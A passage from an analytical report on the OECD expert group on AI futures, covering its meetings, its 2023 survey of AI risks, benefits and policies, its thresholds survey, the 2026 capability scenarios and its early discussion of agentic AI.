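| 2 | 18 and 20 September 2023 | Early survey results, and outlines of good and bad futures |
| 3 | 9 November 2023 | Scenario exercise |
| 4 | Between November 2023 and June 2024 | No published summary |
| 5 | 25 June 2024 | First-year results and subjects for the second year |
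| 6 | 14 November 2024 | Draft international report on AI safety, thresholds survey, projects for 2025 |
| 7 | 17 March 2025 | AI capability scenarios and agentic AI |

In its concept note, the OECD planned 90-minute meetings every six to eight weeks, usually online. The first three meetings came close, with gaps of about ten and seven weeks, but the pace then slowed. The group held seven meetings in about 88 weeks, or one every 14 to 15 weeks on average. At the planned rate, it would have held 12 to 15 meetings.

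The fourth meeting, which is missing from the OECD list of summaries, must have taken place before 25 June 2024, because Francesca Rossi counted that day's meeting as the fifth.

Under the Chatham House Rule, the summaries name the people who gave presentations but not those who spoke in the discussions. The OECD made an exception for the scenario exercise, publishing an attributed summary and a video. The other summaries report what "some" or "several" experts thought, usually without numbers. In June and November 2024, government delegates and experts from other OECD groups could also take part. Readers can follow the arguments, but they usually cannot tell how many members held a view or whether a speaker in 2024 belonged to the group.

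### The survey of August 2023

The survey was the basis for most of the first year's work. According to the OECD summary of the September meeting, the staff collected possible items from research and earlier events, and members suggested changes and checked the list. The final questionnaire had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 on two scales, so a complete response required 262 scores. Some members thought this was too long for a wider audience.

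The first scale measured importance, meaning how much governments should focus on an item given the size and probability of its possible effects. A score of 8 meant that an item was among the most important issues for governments, and 10 that it was the most important. The second measured actionability, meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, with members encouraged to think 10 to 20 years ahead. A score of 0 meant that governments could do nothing useful, 5 that they might partly succeed, and 10 that success was nearly certain.

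Importance scores combined a risk's probability with its size, so two members could give a risk the same score even if one thought it unlikely but catastrophic and the other thought it likely but moderate. Members scored actionability on the assumption that political will already existed, so a high score did not mean that governments were likely to act.

The staff used the average scores to sort the items into four quadrants, some of which they later renamed.

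| | Low actionability | High actionability |
|---|---|---|
| **High importance** | "Heightened attention needed" (first called "dedicated attention needed") | "Policy opportunities" (first called "low-hanging fruit") |
| **Low importance** | "Not high priority" (first called "not worth it") | "Nice to haves" |

They also calculated the variance of the scores, which measures how far answers spread around the average. For example, an invented item, "an international register of the largest AI training runs", might average 8 for importance and 3 for actionability. If the quadrants divide at 5, it needs "heightened attention". Every member could have given it 8 for importance, for a variance of 0, or half could have given it 10 and half 6, for a variance of 4. The item would be in the same quadrant either way, but in the second case members would disagree about how important it was.

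Members worried that readers would mistake low actionability for low priority. In the invented example, a government might ignore the register because it scored only 3 for actionability, even though experts had rated it among the most important issues. The Secretariat promised to explain the difference in its reports.

Members also pointed out that the survey asked much more about AI's impact than about its speed, even though societies can respond better to gradual change. Some suspected that people gave higher scores to subjects they already knew. They thought this might explain why AI safety scored highly and why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits.

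### The scenario exercise

The staff used the early results to prepare the scenario exercise. From the most important fifth of the items, they kept only those in the top half of the actionability scale. This made sense for an exercise about what governments could do, but it excluded problems that members considered both important and hard to solve. This step would have removed the invented register.

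At the September meeting Hamish Hobbs presented the resulting themes as desirable and undesirable futures. In the desirable ones, there are controls on the training and use of high-risk models, countries co-operate on safety, and the benefits of AI reach many people. In the undesirable ones, international competition weakens safety standards, malicious users often misuse AI, and a few people gain most of the benefits. The November exercise was meant to find policies that would lead towards the desirable futures and away from the undesirable ones.

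Members asked the staff to account for countries' different political systems and levels of industrialisation. One member suggested that the scenario for a risk that had already appeared should follow how that risk might develop.

In November 2024, Michael Schönstein told the expert group that its scenarios had been a key input to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on the future of global AI governance. Canada and Greece co-chaired the meeting on 15 and 16 October, and countries outside the OECD also took part (OECD, 2024). The OECD says the discussions helped shape its own strategy on AI governance, but it does not specify how much the scenarios contributed.

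### The paper of November 2024

By June 2024 the list of 131 items had shrunk to 125: 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The OECD summary of that month's meeting does not explain the change, but the staff may have merged some items. The OECD had also posted initial findings on risks and benefits for public comment.

In September 2023 the staff had planned two reports, one on milestones, benefits and risks and the other on solutions and governance. The OECD instead covered both subjects in one paper, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. It lists ten priority benefits, ten risks and ten policies, and reviews what governments were already doing and where gaps remained.

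The OECD's web summary, *AI's potential futures*, sets out all three lists. The benefits include faster scientific progress, higher productivity, better forecasting and more accountable public institutions. The risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, disinformation, unsafe competition between developers, and AI systems whose objectives do not match what people intend. Besides the rules on liability, red lines and safety research, the policies include requiring developers to disclose how they built and tested their systems, managing risk throughout a system's life, retraining workers and preventing excessive concentrations of power.

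The lists give governments a broad agenda, but much of it concerns the present. The OECD describes all ten risks as "present today". AGI appears mainly in a comparison of economic forecasts, which range from a 1–7% rise in global GDP by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over decades if AGI is built. But the OECD also mentions possible "catastrophic consequences" from misaligned objectives, and advises governments to think more about futures in which very advanced AI fundamentally changes wages and employment.

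AI could reduce poverty and inequality if many people share the gains, or increase them if rich countries and individuals get most of the benefit. For such issues, governments need to know what makes one result more likely than the other, and a ranking by importance cannot provide this information.

### Forecasts and governance analogies

Since the survey had not asked when developments might happen, the SFU prepared a forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind. The exercise was meant to estimate the probabilities of benefits and risks that the group had identified. The SFU planned to compare the experts' answers with those of "superforecasters", people with a good record in forecasting who may know little about AI. Rafał Kierzenkowski told members in June 2024 that they would receive invitations in July. The method was new to the OECD, which treated the exercise as an experiment.

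A paper on governance analogies was also under way. It took up an argument from the September 2023 meeting about whether nuclear treaties were a good model for AI, and extended the comparison to other fields, such as biological weapons. The aim was to find which parts of each comparison fitted AI. Rossi told members in June 2024 to expect a draft soon.

The OECD summaries of the next two meetings do not mention results from the forecasting exercise or a finished paper on analogies. The forecasts would have been useful for the group's later scenarios, which have no probabilities attached.

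### The survey on risk thresholds

The work on thresholds, the levels at which extra rules might apply to advanced AI, has produced a published result. Some laws set these thresholds by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

In July 2024, the Secretariat opened the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* on behalf of the group's co-chairs. The consultation document linked thresholds to the group's work, which had ranked controls on building and releasing high-risk systems among the most important measures. It also noted the criticism that compute thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. The consultation closed on 1 October with 45 participants.

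A separate survey asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56) and firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43).

Respondents disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by training compute. On average, those from companies slightly opposed using compute to identify systems that needed further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). This split is consistent with respondents' strong agreement that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set.

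In its summary of the November 2024 meeting, the OECD described the 166 respondents as members of its network, but 111 of the people invited came from outside it. About two-thirds of those who gave their location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada, although the group had wanted to include views from poorer countries.

The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds were a good tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. Participants at the November meeting also raised the question of whether they were. They compared thresholds to speed limits, which make sense because danger rises substantially above a certain speed, and doubted that all AI risks follow this pattern. The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute continued the discussion with experts at the AI Action Summit in February 2025.

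### From the 2025 proposal to the 2026 scenarios

In March 2025, Schönstein presented a plan for scenarios of AI's capabilities. In February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues published a paper that kept the plan's idea of four levels of progress but changed much else.

| | Proposal of March 2025 | Paper of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target year | 2035 | 2030 |
| Scenarios | Plateau, incremental, substantial or transformative advance | Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates |
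| Measures of capability | Performance on particular tasks, range of tasks, continual learning | Nine OECD indicators, from language to robotics |
| Likelihood | Assess the relative likelihood of each scenario | No probabilities |
| Policy | Assess the implications of each scenario | Prepare for the full range |

Some of these changes follow comments that members made at the March meeting, according to the OECD summary. Members thought that AI might advance too quickly for 2035 to be the only date, and that policymakers needed to know what could happen by 2030. Some questioned whether continual learning, a system's ability to learn while in use, deserved its own category, since developers could achieve much the same effect by updating their models regularly.

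Members also warned that two systems at the same general level could have very different abilities. Hobbs and colleagues added two variants to each scenario, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", in which some abilities advance faster than others.

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and still need detailed instructions and checking. If it slows, they become useful assistants for clearly defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. If progress continues at its recent pace, they can do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people in most or all abilities, though robots still mostly lag behind human workers.

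The scenarios draw on published research, foresight methods, expert interviews and extrapolation from past trends. The extrapolations use studies by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by the time a human expert needs for them. In "Progress Stalls", this length doubles from its 2025 level and then stops growing, with AI able to complete four-hour software tasks at least half the time. In "Progress Slows", each further doubling takes 30% longer, and the length reaches two days in 2030. In "Progress Accelerates", each doubling takes 10% less time, and the length reaches more than a month in 2030. Fairly small differences in the assumed rate therefore lead to very different results within five years.

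The paper does not assign probabilities to its scenarios because the uncertainty was considered too great. The nine experts interviewed for it found a wide range of outcomes plausible, but the performance they expected in 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". Nine people are a small sample, however, and the paper's evidence ends in October 2025.

Members of the expert group reviewed the proposed scenarios, and the OECD staff who wrote the paper refined them in response. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio contributed more directly, as two of the nine experts interviewed.

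The OECD (2026) listed the paper among its new work around the India AI Impact Summit that month. It says the paper also informed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the successor to the report that Bengio had presented to the group in draft, but does not identify which findings were used. Hobbs and colleagues, in turn, thank members of the 2026 report's writing team for their input.

### Agentic AI

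The group's other subject in March 2025 was agentic AI. Ashley Zlatinov of Anthropic demonstrated how the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help congressional staff by analysing legislation, suggesting policies and drafting emails. Participants worried that errors would build up over several steps and wanted people to check the work at critical points. They also asked whether users or developers should be liable for what an agent did.

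Rossi proposed collecting definitions and real examples of agentic AI. Some experts argued that AI systems had always pursued objectives, and that the important change was their new ability to act, for instance by sending emails or modifying files. Another expert doubted that systems built so differently formed a single category. Rossi said sub-groups would compare existing definitions.

### Promised and delivered outputs

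In the concept note of July 2023, the OECD named four outputs that the group would inform.

| Promised output | What followed |
|---|---|
| A summary of each meeting | Published summaries of six of the seven known meetings |
| A stocktaking of research and expert opinion | Initial findings online, then the paper of November 2024 |
| A report for the AI-WIPS programme | Not among the first-year results that Rossi presented in June 2024 |
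| A capstone report with conclusions and policy recommendations | Partly covered by the paper of November 2024 |

The AI-WIPS work had at least reached the planning stage by September 2023, when Alistair Nolan of the OECD presented ideas for a joint workshop, tentatively planned for the second quarter of 2024. The proposed subjects were AI in policymaking, materials science, socially useful robots, and the danger that scientific AI could help people design toxic substances. Rossi's review of the first year does not mention the workshop either.

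The thresholds survey and the 2026 scenarios were not on the original list, but the OECD had left room for new ideas. The capstone report was supposed to combine the group's findings into one account with policy recommendations. The 2024 paper makes recommendations, but it came out before the work on capability scenarios, and the 2026 paper that presents those scenarios does not identify which policies would suit each one.
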